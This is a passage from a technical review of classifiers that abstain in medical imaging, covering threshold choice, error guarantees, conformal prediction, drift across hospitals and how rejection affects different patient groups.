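| Maximum selective error | A hospital that lets answers go out without a human check | The number of refusals, and the split between misses and false alarms |
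| Maximum share of refusals | A department with a fixed number of reading hours | The error rate |

The three approaches can lead to very different points on the same curve. In the colorectal study, a department able to reread only 4% of the 900 slides would have had to accept errors in about 5% of the rest. A 1% limit on errors would have required rejecting between 16% and 50% of slides. A department willing to reread ten slides to avoid one error would also have chosen a rejection rate in that range.

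A limit on workload is the easiest to apply because the developer needs no labels, only the confidence score below which, say, 10% of recent images fall. But if the images get worse, the department still rereads only 10% of them, and errors increase unnoticed.

When a disease is rare, a classifier can meet a limit on selective error and still miss many of the sick patients. In the London programme, calling everyone normal would have met a 1% limit comfortably. For screening, the limit should apply to the share of sick patients whom the classifier calls normal.

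Any rejection threshold implies a judgement about how many extra readings are worth doing to find one more patient, even if nobody made that judgement explicitly. Choosing the London cut-off that missed four patients over the one that missed none in effect means deciding that finding each of those patients is not worth about 2,600 extra readings. It seems better to discuss that judgement openly before choosing the threshold.

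### A guaranteed error rate

A threshold that meets a 1% limit on the calibration set may exceed it on new patients, especially if the developer picked the most generous threshold that passed. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that allows for this. The developer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate, m labelled images and δ, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Then:

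1. Sort the images by confidence and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the images above the threshold (n) and the errors among them (k).
3. Calculate an upper limit b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more images. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for s steps, where s is log₂ m rounded up.

The limit b in step 3 is the solution of

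Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / s, summed over j from 0 to k

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were b. Any higher error rate would make so few errors implausible. Dividing δ by s accounts for the search, because each threshold the developer tries is another chance to be misled by a lucky sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with a δ of 0.001. For a target error rate of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 2%, it answered 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong. The test error never exceeded the calculated limit in any of their experiments, which also covered photographs in 100 and 1,000 classes. The guarantee applies only to new images from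 the same source as the calibration images, so the threshold needs to be checked again at a different hospital.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a closely related method that scans across thresholds and calculates the same kind of upper limit at each one. It explains that simpler methods fail here because raising the threshold does not always improve selective accuracy, as in the invented rankings earlier.

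### How many calibration images a guarantee takes

If the threshold is fixed beforehand and the classifier makes no errors on n answered calibration images, the equation reduces to

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ

For b = 1% and δ = 5%, n is 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. So 299 answered images without an error certify an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Errors push the number up quickly:

| Certified error rate (95% confidence) | No errors | One error | Two errors |
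|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts include only answered images, so at 70% coverage, getting 299 answers requires about 430 calibration images. Searching for the threshold on the same images requires more error-free answers, because the 5% allowed chance that the error limit fails is split across the steps of the search. With 1,000 calibration images, the search takes ten steps, each step is allowed 0.5%, and a 1% limit requires 528 error-free answers instead of 299.

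The table also shows why a stricter threshold can produce a weaker guarantee. If a developer with 1,000 calibration images raises the threshold until the classifier answers only 100, all correctly, the certified error rate is 3%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows this effect on real images, using 500 calibration images for skin lesions and 1,000 and 10,000 for lymph node slides. The guaranteed accuracy began to fall past a certain rejection rate because too few answered images remained. For the lymph node slides, improving the guarantee further beyond 40% rejection took far more than 1,000 calibration images.

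The Pap smear ensemble gave 668 answers without error, but Albzour and Lam chose the rejection threshold using the same predictions. If they had fixed it beforehand, those answers would have certified an error rate of at most 0.45%. Correcting for a ten-step threshold search, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, raises that limit to 0.8%. Even this limit would not apply to any single classifier, because the 917 predictions came from five separately trained ensembles, each with its own temperatures.

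None of this separates misses from false alarms, and Geifman and El-Yaniv list separate control of the two as an open problem. A developer can still limit misses by applying the same equation to sick patients alone. To certify with 95% confidence that the classifier calls at most 1% of sick patients normal, the developer needs a calibration set with 299 sick patients, none of whom the classifier called normal. The number of healthy patients in the set doesn't matter. At the prevalence in the London programme, finding 299 people with active tuberculosis would take about 134,000 X-rays.

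The actual London result was four misses among 87 patients, for which the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10%. Accounting for the cut-off having been chosen on those same patients would raise that limit. Few published classifiers have been tested on enough sick patients to support a claim that misses are rare.

### Answering only when conformal prediction leaves one label

In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the developer gives each calibration image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class. With n calibration images, the cut-off c is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The label set for a new image contains every class that the network gives a probability of at least 1 − c. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true class with a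 probability of at least 1 − ε, a property called set validity.

The method becomes a rejection rule if the system answers only when the set has exactly one member. Suppose there are two classes and c is 0.90, so the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.10. An image with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 gets one label, and an image with 0.85 and 0.15 gets both. The system therefore refuses every image whose highest class probability is 0.90 or lower, so 0.90 acts as an ordinary rejection threshold, chosen by a different method.

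The guarantee does not carry over to the answers. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out what happens with two classes. A set with both labels can't be wrong, and an empty set is always wrong, so the remaining failures all fall on the one-label sets:

error among answers = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

If the prediction sets have 95% validity, none are empty and 60% of images get a single label, the error rate among those single-label answers is 5/60, or 8.3%. If only 40% of images got a single label, it would be 12.5%. Mehrtens and colleagues give a more extreme pair of cases, both with 90% set validity. In the first, 80% of patients get a correct single label, 10% get a wrong one and 10% get both labels, so one answer in nine is wrong. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label,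 so every answer is wrong.

Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that nobody should use conformal prediction to select accurate answers, and that procedures like Geifman and El-Yaniv's are the right tool. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues are more positive, since developers can at least use their formula to estimate the error rate, even for new patients whose images have no labels. If a hospital runs 1,000 new images with ε = 5%, and 700 get one label and none get an empty set, about 50 of the 700 answers should be wrong. But the formula is exact only when the true label arrives after each prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the developer has to adjust the formula for the size of that set.

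The formula gives the error rate but doesn't let the developer choose the coverage. With one simple classifier on a chemical dataset, no value of ε gave exactly one label to more than about 40% of cases, so the lowest possible rejection rate was about 60%. Some rejection rates had two different error rates, depending on ε.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a two-label set as an ambiguous image and an empty set as an unfamiliar one. This makes sense for their nearest-neighbour score, which measures distance from known examples. With class probabilities, however, an empty set would also indicate an ambiguous image, because two probabilities that sum to one can both fall below the cut-off only when both are near 0.5.

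With many classes, a developer can relax the rule and reject an image only when its set exceeds a chosen size, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes. A set of two skin conditions with the same treatment may well be useful to a doctor. Mehrtens and colleagues found less benefit when they grouped seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, because most of the sets then contained both. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) is designed to produce more one-label sets, and so more answers, at the same set validity. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which images to answer and a second to set the size of the label sets, so that the guarantee applies to the answered images. The 2017 procedure is still the more direct choice for a hospital that wants a limit on wrong answers from a two-class classifier.

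### Four findings on one chest X-ray

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, which complicates the decision to decline an answer. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Yehudit Aperstein and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a network already trained on chest X-rays, to detect four findings: an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion), fluid in the lungs (edema) and lung tissue filled with fluid or pus (consolidation). They drew 122,830 X-rays from four public collections and put equal numbers from each collection in every training batch. For each finding, the network gives a separate probability p that it is present. The share of images showing each finding ranged from 1.6% for edema to 9.7% for cardiomegaly.

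They tried two rejection rules. The first treats a finding as uncertain when the entropy of its probability is above a threshold. The second treats it as uncertain when the interval p ± w around its probability p includes 0.5. If w is the same for every image, as the description implies, then for a single finding both rules set aside probabilities too close to 0.5 and can differ only in how wide that band is.

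The team tried entropy thresholds between the 75th and 95th percentiles for correctly classified images. They kept the one with the highest AUC among the accepted images, with rejections capped at 25% by default. The thresholds ranged from 0.58, which rejects probabilities between about 0.27 and 0.73, to 0.69, which rejects only those between about 0.46 and 0.54.

The table gives results before and after entropy-based rejection. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of positive answers that are correct.

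| Dataset | Finding | AUC (%) | F1 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Cardiomegaly | 77.2 → 78.1 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 15.5% |
| PadChest | Effusion | 89.0 → 88.6 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 36.0% |
| PadChest | Edema | 75.6 → 78.8 | 0.64 → 0.60 | 15.0% |
| PadChest | Consolidation | 80.7 → 80.9 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 25.1% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Cardiomegaly | 68.7 → 70.9 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 25.2% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Effusion | 80.9 → 78.6 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 45.7% |
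| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Edema | 69.1 → 67.9 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 29.4% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Consolidation | 73.3 → 68.0 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 43.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Cardiomegaly | 82.7 → 83.2 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 2.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Effusion | 90.7 → 91.1 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 3.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Edema | 75.2 → 75.4 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Consolidation | 82.9 → 83.0 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 1.7% |

AUC rose in eight of the twelve rows, but in the four MIMIC-CXR rows rejection was so rare that it hardly changed anything. On NIH ChestX-ray14, the system rejected between 25% and 46% of cases, and AUC still fell for three of the four findings, including a drop from 73.3 to 68.0 for consolidation. AUC can fall after rejection even when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, so these drops are hard to interpret, and so are the gains elsewhere. The paper does not report selective error or sensitivity at each threshold,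 which would have settled whether rejection helped.

All four rejection rates on NIH and two on PadChest exceed the default cap of 25%. Either the team raised the cap, or the threshold met it on the calibration images but not on the evaluation images. The second problem can happen with any limit on workload.

A second comparison tested the two rules across the findings. The reported average AUC was highest for entropy, at 0.83, against 0.81 for intervals and 0.79 without rejection. But the four values listed for each method average 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. Based on those values, entropy gained only about 0.015 over no rejection, and for consolidation it was much worse (0.77 against 0.87).

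The rule for combining the findings is a bigger problem than any of these numbers. The system rejects an image only if it is uncertain about all four findings. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so the network will nearly always be confident that at least one is absent. The system would therefore accept an X-ray with a 2% probability of cardiomegaly and a 50% probability of consolidation, even though its consolidation prediction is no better than a guess.

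Suppose each of four findings is uncertain on 30% of images, independently of the others. A system that rejects an image only when all four are uncertain would reject 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of images and accept more than 99%, even though 76% of images have at least one uncertain finding. Real findings are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the system would still accept images with uncertain findings.

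The rejection rates in the table also don't match this rule. If the system rejects whole images, each dataset should have one rejection rate, but the table gives four. The published rates more likely count uncertain findings, in which case the share of X-rays rejected entirely can't exceed the smallest rate for each dataset: 15.0% on PadChest, 25.2% on NIH and 0.9% on MIMIC-CXR.

The opposite rule, accepting an image only if the predictions for all four findings are confident, would refuse most X-rays in the example above. A better design handles each finding separately, reporting the confident predictions and marking the other findings as not assessed. A clinician still has to open every X-ray with an unassessed finding, so the system saves reading time only on X-rays where it assesses all four.

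### One threshold or one for each class

Each class may need its own threshold because a wrong "normal" is worse than a wrong "abnormal", as in the cost example, and because a network may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues fit a separate temperature for each class and then a separate threshold for each predicted class. Their candidate thresholds are the confidence scores of the network's mistakes on validation images. They use a binomial test to discard any threshold at which significantly more than half of the rejected predictions are correct, then choose the remaining threshold with the best selective accuracy.

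On one invented two-class problem, the method raised selective accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with answering everything. On another, 61.5% of the rejected test predictions were correct, which was above the method's target, so thresholds that met the target on validation images did not always meet it on new ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each class takes more calibration images than setting a single threshold. To certify a 1% error rate for each of four predicted classes, with 95% confidence in all four claims together, each class needs 437 error-free answers, or 1,748 in total, while a single claim about all answers needs 299. But a single threshold can give poor results for a rare class even when the overall result is good. In the seven-class skin data of Mehrtens and colleagues, conformal prediction met its overall target, but set validity was above the required level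 only for moles, the most common class, and fell below it for every other class, including melanoma.

A class-wise version of conformal prediction fixes this by comparing a possible melanoma only with the melanomas in the calibration set. It needs 99 melanomas to guarantee that at most 1% of melanomas will get a label set that omits melanoma. This is fewer than 299 because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. If the lowest-scoring melanoma sets the cut-off, the chance that the true miss rate is above 1% is 37% with 99 melanomas and 5% with 299.

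Two or three classes with many sick patients can each have their own threshold. For rarer classes, a reasonable compromise is to group them by how serious a miss would be and set one threshold per group, or to send every suspected case to a clinician regardless of the classifier's confidence.

### Thresholds chosen on the test images

The measured error rate at a threshold is biased if the developer chose the threshold using the same images, as may have happened in Alshamlan's brain tumour study. That study's classifier rejected an image if its highest class probability was below 0.6 or the entropy of its class probabilities was above 1.0. The entropy condition adds little, because with four classes it can reject an extra image only when the highest probability is between 0.60 and about 0.67.

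The same thing appears to have happened in a prostate MRI study by Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on 2,303 image slices from 410 patients and used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per slice. The confidence score was 1 minus the ratio of the 50 outputs' variance to 0.25, the largest variance possible. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of being right. With a threshold of 0.8, the system answered 80.8% of the slices and was right on 94.6% of those, compared with 79.3% of all slices.

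The paper calls the threshold predefined in one place, but elsewhere says the team chose 0.8 after repeated experiments because it gave the best balance. The study used five-fold cross-validation on all 410 patients and had no separate test patients, so those experiments most likely used the same predictions that the paper reports.

The bias from this is probably small, because with 1,861 answered slices, a slightly lucky cut-off could not explain a rise of 15 percentage points. It is more suspicious that only 65 of the 442 rejected slices (15%) had a correct prediction. With two classes, reversing every rejected prediction would make 85% of them correct. Uncertain predictions should not be wrong this consistently, which suggests a systematic fault in the classifier. The paper's comparison of the system's 94.6% with a senior radiologist's 90.8% is also suspect, because the radiologist had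 to read every slice, including those the system rejected.

Small test sets are much more vulnerable. If the network makes about four mistakes on a Pap smear calibration set of 110 images, a developer could easily find a threshold that excludes all four and leaves 90 correct answers. Even if the developer had fixed that threshold beforehand, 90 correct answers out of 90 would only support an upper bound of 3.3% on the error rate, which is about the same as the network's error rate without rejection.

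## New hospitals and different patient groups

The guarantees described above hold only for images from the same source as the calibration set. At another hospital, the scanners, the patients and the share of people who are sick are different, and any of these differences, known as distribution shifts, can make a carefully chosen threshold wrong. These shifts tend to occur together. For example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) classifies the step between two public collections of American chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, as a change in scanner, population and disease prevalence.

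Moving a classifier to a new hospital or patient group can change what a confidence score means, how many images fall below the threshold, or both. Suppose a classifier answers 800 of every 1,000 images at its first hospital and gets 2% of those answers wrong. At a second hospital, the same threshold might again let it answer 800, but with 10% of the answers wrong. Staff would probably not notice the extra errors, because their workload would be as planned. At a third hospital, it might answer only 400, still with 2% wrong, and the radiologists would soon notice the extra work. Staff can count refusals without labelled images, but need them to measure the error rate.

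### Tuberculosis classifiers on a second collection

Hansun and colleagues tested rejection across two X-ray collections, which few tuberculosis studies do. They added calibration after training and a rejection rule to classifiers they had built on EfficientNet features (sizes B0 to B3). The first two rows below show results from five-fold cross-validation within one collection, without rejection. In the last two rows, the classifier trained on one collection and answered only some of the images in the other. The error counts are calculated from the percentages.

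| Trained on | Tested on | Coverage | Accuracy on answered images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Montgomery | 100% | 94.89% | 7 of 138 |
| Shenzhen | Shenzhen | 100% | 92.75% | 48 of 662 |
| Montgomery | Shenzhen | 63% | 83.57% | about 69 of 417 |
| Shenzhen | Montgomery | 82% | 88.50% | 13 of 113 |

The Montgomery classifier declined to classify more than a third of the Shenzhen X-rays and still made more mistakes there than the Shenzhen classifier made while answering every image. The same happened in the other direction. Rejection therefore did not fully offset the accuracy lost by moving to a new hospital, though it may have reduced the loss. The abstract does not report the accuracy of the transferred classifiers without rejection, so we cannot tell how much rejection helped. It also does not report the threshold or separate missed tuberculosis from false alarms. The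 Montgomery classifier's weaker result may also partly reflect its much smaller training set.

### The ranking transfers better than the threshold

In a larger study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) fine-tuned DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They chose a threshold for each finding using the NIH X-rays, then ran both networks, unchanged, on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

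Both networks still ranked patients well. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two datasets shared. On a slightly different list of findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on each Hanoi label, whereas the NIH labels came from an automatic search of written reports.

The thresholds did much worse. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 flagged 1 of the 121 X-rays that showed edema (1%, against 42% at NIH) and 30 of the 220 that showed an enlarged heart (14%, against 41%). Its AUC for both findings was still above 0.82, so it usually scored X-rays with the finding higher than X-rays without it. Detection rates rose for other findings. ViT-B/16 caught 70% of cases of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) at Stanford and 50% at NIH.

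Patients with edema must have received lower scores at Stanford than at NIH. Edema was far more common in the Stanford sample (17% of X-rays against 2%), but prevalence alone cannot explain the missed cases, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have edema. The Stanford patients were older, and among those with a recorded view, 84% of X-rays were taken from front to back, as is usual for people too ill to stand, compared with 38% at NIH. The criteria for labeling edema may also differ between the two datasets.

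Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether a confidence score could warn a reader that a particular answer was wrong. In the half of the NIH test patients used for this, DenseNet-121 flagged 9,296 findings, of which 5,908 (64%) were wrong according to the labels. Some of these were probably right, because the labels come from a search of reports, which misses findings that the radiologist saw but did not write down. The confidence score was the margin, the distance between the network's raw score for a finding and that finding's threshold. It separated right flags from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.646, where 0.5 is chance. It worked better on unflagged findings, where an error is a missed disease, with AUCs from 0.697 to 0.842.

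A score this weak helps only a little. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags cut the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points at each site. In Hanoi it fell from 57% to 42%, still far too high to act on the flags without checking them.

Many products also show a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the answer, in the hope that a reader will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part. The team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this to the confidence score. The AUC for detecting errors never rose by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi the addition made DenseNet-121's error detection worse. The combined score counted focus on the chest against an answer because at NIH such focus had gone with slightly more errors, but in Hanoi it went with correct answers. The maps probably helped so little because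 a confident false alarm rests on strong evidence inside the chest, just as a correct flag does. The study had no human readers, so it does not show whether radiologists could get something from the maps that this measure missed.

### A mammography threshold that needed resetting

A threshold can also go out of date at the hospital that set it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google system that reads mammograms, first on 115,973 past cases from Britain's National Health Service and then live on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24. The system's answers in the live phase did not affect anyone's care. The system uses its threshold to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests, not whether to abstain, but the threshold is still a cut-off on a score and can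 go out of date in the same way.

The team had set the threshold on older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system's ranking accuracy had not changed, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and new data. The team moved to a stricter threshold, and for the rest of the study the system recalled 6.7% and 10.0% of women, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at each service.

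Kelly and colleagues had set the rule for this reset in advance. The system's recall rate could exceed the first reader's by at most two percentage points, and the predicted number of cases going to an arbitration panel had to stay below 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. They used recall rates because screening outcomes take years to become known. After the reset, the system's recall rate at the second service was still well over the limit (10.0% against 4.7%), so one adjustment was not enough.

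They attribute several changes to the eight-year gap. Newer mammography machines had come into use, and in the older data the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model and 6.3% of those on its predecessor. The human readers' specificity had also risen, and the mix of cases differed. Recall rates varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to tell from chance.

The share of refused images can also drift. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three kinds of network to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients. They set a confidence threshold to keep 70% of the scans in one outside collection of 15, then applied it to a second outside collection of 118. Two of the networks kept 8 to 13 percentage points more than intended, while SwinUNETR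 kept only 40.7%. Fifteen scans are very few for setting any threshold, though the other two networks missed the target by less with the same 15. Rejection rates also varied widely in the chest X-ray system of Aperstein and colleagues, from 0.9% to 45.7% depending on the finding and the source.

Two of the three liver networks were also underconfident on the small collection and overconfident on the large one. ECE measures the size of the calibration error but not its direction, so it did not show this reversal. Correcting the underconfidence on the small collection would have made the overconfidence on the large one worse.

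### Correcting for a different prevalence

One kind of shift has an exact correction. If the sick patients at two hospitals look alike, and so do the healthy ones, and only the share of sick patients differs, then

new odds = p / (1 − p) × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here p is the classifier's probability of disease, π₁ is the prevalence in its training data and π₂ is the prevalence at the new hospital. The corrected probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

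Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives an image a score of 0.90. At a prevalence of 50%, that score corresponds to nine sick patients for every healthy one. In a screening clinic where 1% of people are sick, there are 99 healthy people for each sick one, so the same score corresponds to 9 sick patients for every 99 healthy ones, and the probability of disease is 9/108, or 0.083.

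The correction never changes the order of the patients by disease score, but it does change which images the classifier should refuse:

| Original score | Confidence before correction | Corrected probability at 1% prevalence | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 ("normal") | 0.001 | 0.999 ("normal") |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.990 ("normal") |
| 0.90 | 0.90 ("abnormal") | 0.083 | 0.917 ("normal") |
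| 0.99 | 0.99 ("abnormal") | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 ("abnormal") | 0.910 | 0.910 ("abnormal") |

With a confidence threshold of 0.90, the uncorrected classifier rejects images that score between 0.10 and 0.90. After the correction, it instead rejects images whose original scores were between about 0.917 and 0.999, all of which it would previously have classified as abnormal. Temperature scaling can't do this because it never shifts all the scores in one direction.

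The Montgomery and Shenzhen collections hold roughly as many X-rays with tuberculosis as without. If a classifier trained on them gave a patient a score of 0.90, the probability of tuberculosis would be about 2% at the London screening programme's prevalence of 2 in 1,000.

The formula is valid only under three conditions. First, the scores must be well calibrated at the original prevalence. Second, π₁ must be the prevalence the network effectively learned from, which can differ from the dataset's. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, weighted rare positive images up to eight times as heavily as negative ones during training, which raises the scores much as extra positive images would. Third, patients with the disease must look alike at both hospitals, which the edema patients at NIH and Stanford evidently did not. If this third condition fails, the new hospital needs its own labelled images.

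### Which images the classifier refuses

Rejection can raise accuracy after a shift while leaving the most dangerous errors in place. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained an ensemble of five networks to tell diseased from normal tissue in images from inside the digestive tract. When they split the images at random, the AUC was 0.994. When they instead trained on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on the 5,909 images with other resolutions, to simulate a change of equipment, the AUC fell to 0.723. The smaller training set must account for some of that fall, as they acknowledge.

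On the second test, refusing the images with the highest entropy and answering only the most certain 25% raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. Most of the gain was in specificity, which reached 0.985. Sensitivity among the answered images was only 0.611, up from 0.417 or 0.461 (the paper gives both figures). From these numbers, about 525 of the roughly 1,480 answered images showed disease, and the classifier called about 200 of them normal. Nearly one in five of its most confident "normal" answers was therefore wrong.

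The model refused images of some diseases more often than others. Mild and moderate ulcerative colitis, an inflammation whose early grades look close to normal, had the highest average entropy, while polyps and severe inflammation of the gullet had much lower values. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues consider this desirable because experts also disagree about early colitis. But it also means that the accuracy on answered images mostly reflects the easy diseases.

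Recalibrating with temperature scaling on labelled images from the new resolutions cut the ECE from 0.172 to about 0.04. The fitted temperature was about 3, which shows how overconfident the ensemble had been. The AUC stayed at 0.72, so a hospital would have had well-calibrated probabilities from a classifier that still separated the classes poorly.

In the liver study, the refused scans mostly had small tumours. At 70% coverage, the best network refused 35 of the 118 scans. The median tumour volume was 1.9 mL in the refused scans and 27 mL in the accepted ones, and two-thirds of the refused scans had less than 5 mL of tumour. Only 2% of the training patients had so little tumour, compared with 31% of the patients in the new collection. The refusals were well chosen, because the network's outlines on those 35 scans were almost entirely wrong. Refusing them reduced complete failures from 28.8%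 of all scans to 7.2% of the accepted ones.

Much of this improvement came from refusing scans in which the network found no tumour. These made up 22 of the 35 refused scans, and refusing them alone raised the average overlap with the correct outline from 0.366 to 0.450. Ranking the rest by confidence and refusing 13 more raised it to 0.516. Refusing every scan with an empty outline works only because every patient in the collection had a tumour. In a clinic that also scans healthy livers, an empty outline is often correct, so the same rule would often refuse correct results.

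The safeguard can fail when a network confidently outlines the wrong structure. In the scans where SwinUNETR missed the tumour completely, its highest probability averaged about 0.98 because it had outlined something else, in one case the spleen. Averaging the three networks did not help, because they had all learned from the same 103 patients and tended to fail on the same scans. An ensemble of different architectures is therefore weak protection when the training data lack an entire group of patients.

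Other studies report that models tended to refuse the cases they were more likely to get wrong. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, refusing the 20% most uncertain images raised accuracy from 89.7% to 95.1%, and sensitivity among the answered images also rose for melanoma and two other skin cancers. *Self-supervised 3D deep learning on preoperative contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026), whose model predicts how far esophageal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, reports that declining to classify 30% of patients at outside hospitals raised the AUC from 0.860 to about 0.905. The second result is weaker evidence, since AUC can rise after rejection merely because the mix of patients has changed.

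### How rejection can widen gaps between groups

A classifier may serve a recognizable group of patients badly, and rejection can leave that group worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain why using a margin for each prediction, which is a different quantity from the margin in the X-ray study. Their margin equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is half the log-odds of the predicted class, so 0 means a probability of 50% and 1 means 88%. A rejection threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1.

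Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margins in three groups of patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages:

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy, all answered | Share answered at threshold 1 | Accuracy on answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Group A gains 12 points of accuracy and group B only 8, so the gap between them grows. Group C loses 8 points because the classifier is more confident in its wrong predictions for this group than in its right ones, so a higher threshold removes more right answers than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this general kind, accuracy always rises with the threshold if the group's accuracy starts above 50% and always falls if it starts below.

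Even a group that starts above 50% accuracy is likely to do worse than it would with a comparison classifier that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. To match or beat that comparison for the worst group, a real classifier needs unusually many borderline predictions there. If the error rate is 30% in the worst group and 10% elsewhere, borderline predictions must be at least three times as common in the worst group as in the others. This rarely happened in the paper's simulations.

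For the one medical dataset among their five, they trained a network to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays from CheXpert. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube, and a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be undiagnosed and untreated. As the network refused more X-rays, its overall accuracy rose. Accuracy for this group rose a little at some thresholds, fell at others, and stayed well below the random-spread comparison throughout.

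One remedy is to train with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst instead of the average loss. Networks trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before any rejection, and rejection then improved accuracy in every group, though a small gap remained on the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training images, so someone must first identify the groups, and patient records have no field for a group such as "effusion without a tube".

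The concern extends beyond shortcuts such as chest tubes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty concentrates in groups with few training examples, so refusing uncertain cases can amplify existing differences. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups. Neither paper is about medical images. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) studies fairness and deferral together in medical imaging, with a benchmark that measures accuracy, differences between groups and the amount of human work. Its proposed method did better on that benchmark than methods that handle fairness and deferral separately. Few studies have directly tested rejection by age, sex or race on medical images.

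The best recent evidence on race concerns ordinary classification thresholds, not rejection thresholds. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 133 classifiers, 117 of them for chest X-rays, built on 13 pretrained networks. It used more than 700,000 X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups, but the groups' error rates did differ significantly when the same threshold was used for all of them.

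The X-ray and mammography studies showed the same pattern, but across hospitals or years rather than across groups inside one hospital. This is fairly good news because a hospital can adjust a threshold without building a new model. But Lotfinia and colleagues did not test rejection, and similar AUCs do not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in each group. Jones and colleagues' results are a reason to check.

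### Checks before and after installation

A hospital that adopts an abstaining classifier can find most of these problems with fairly little effort if it decides beforehand what would count as a problem.

1. **Run the classifier silently on consecutive patients.** Consecutive patients give the true local rejection rate and prevalence, which a hand-picked set does not. A silent run of a few weeks was enough to expose the mammography threshold.

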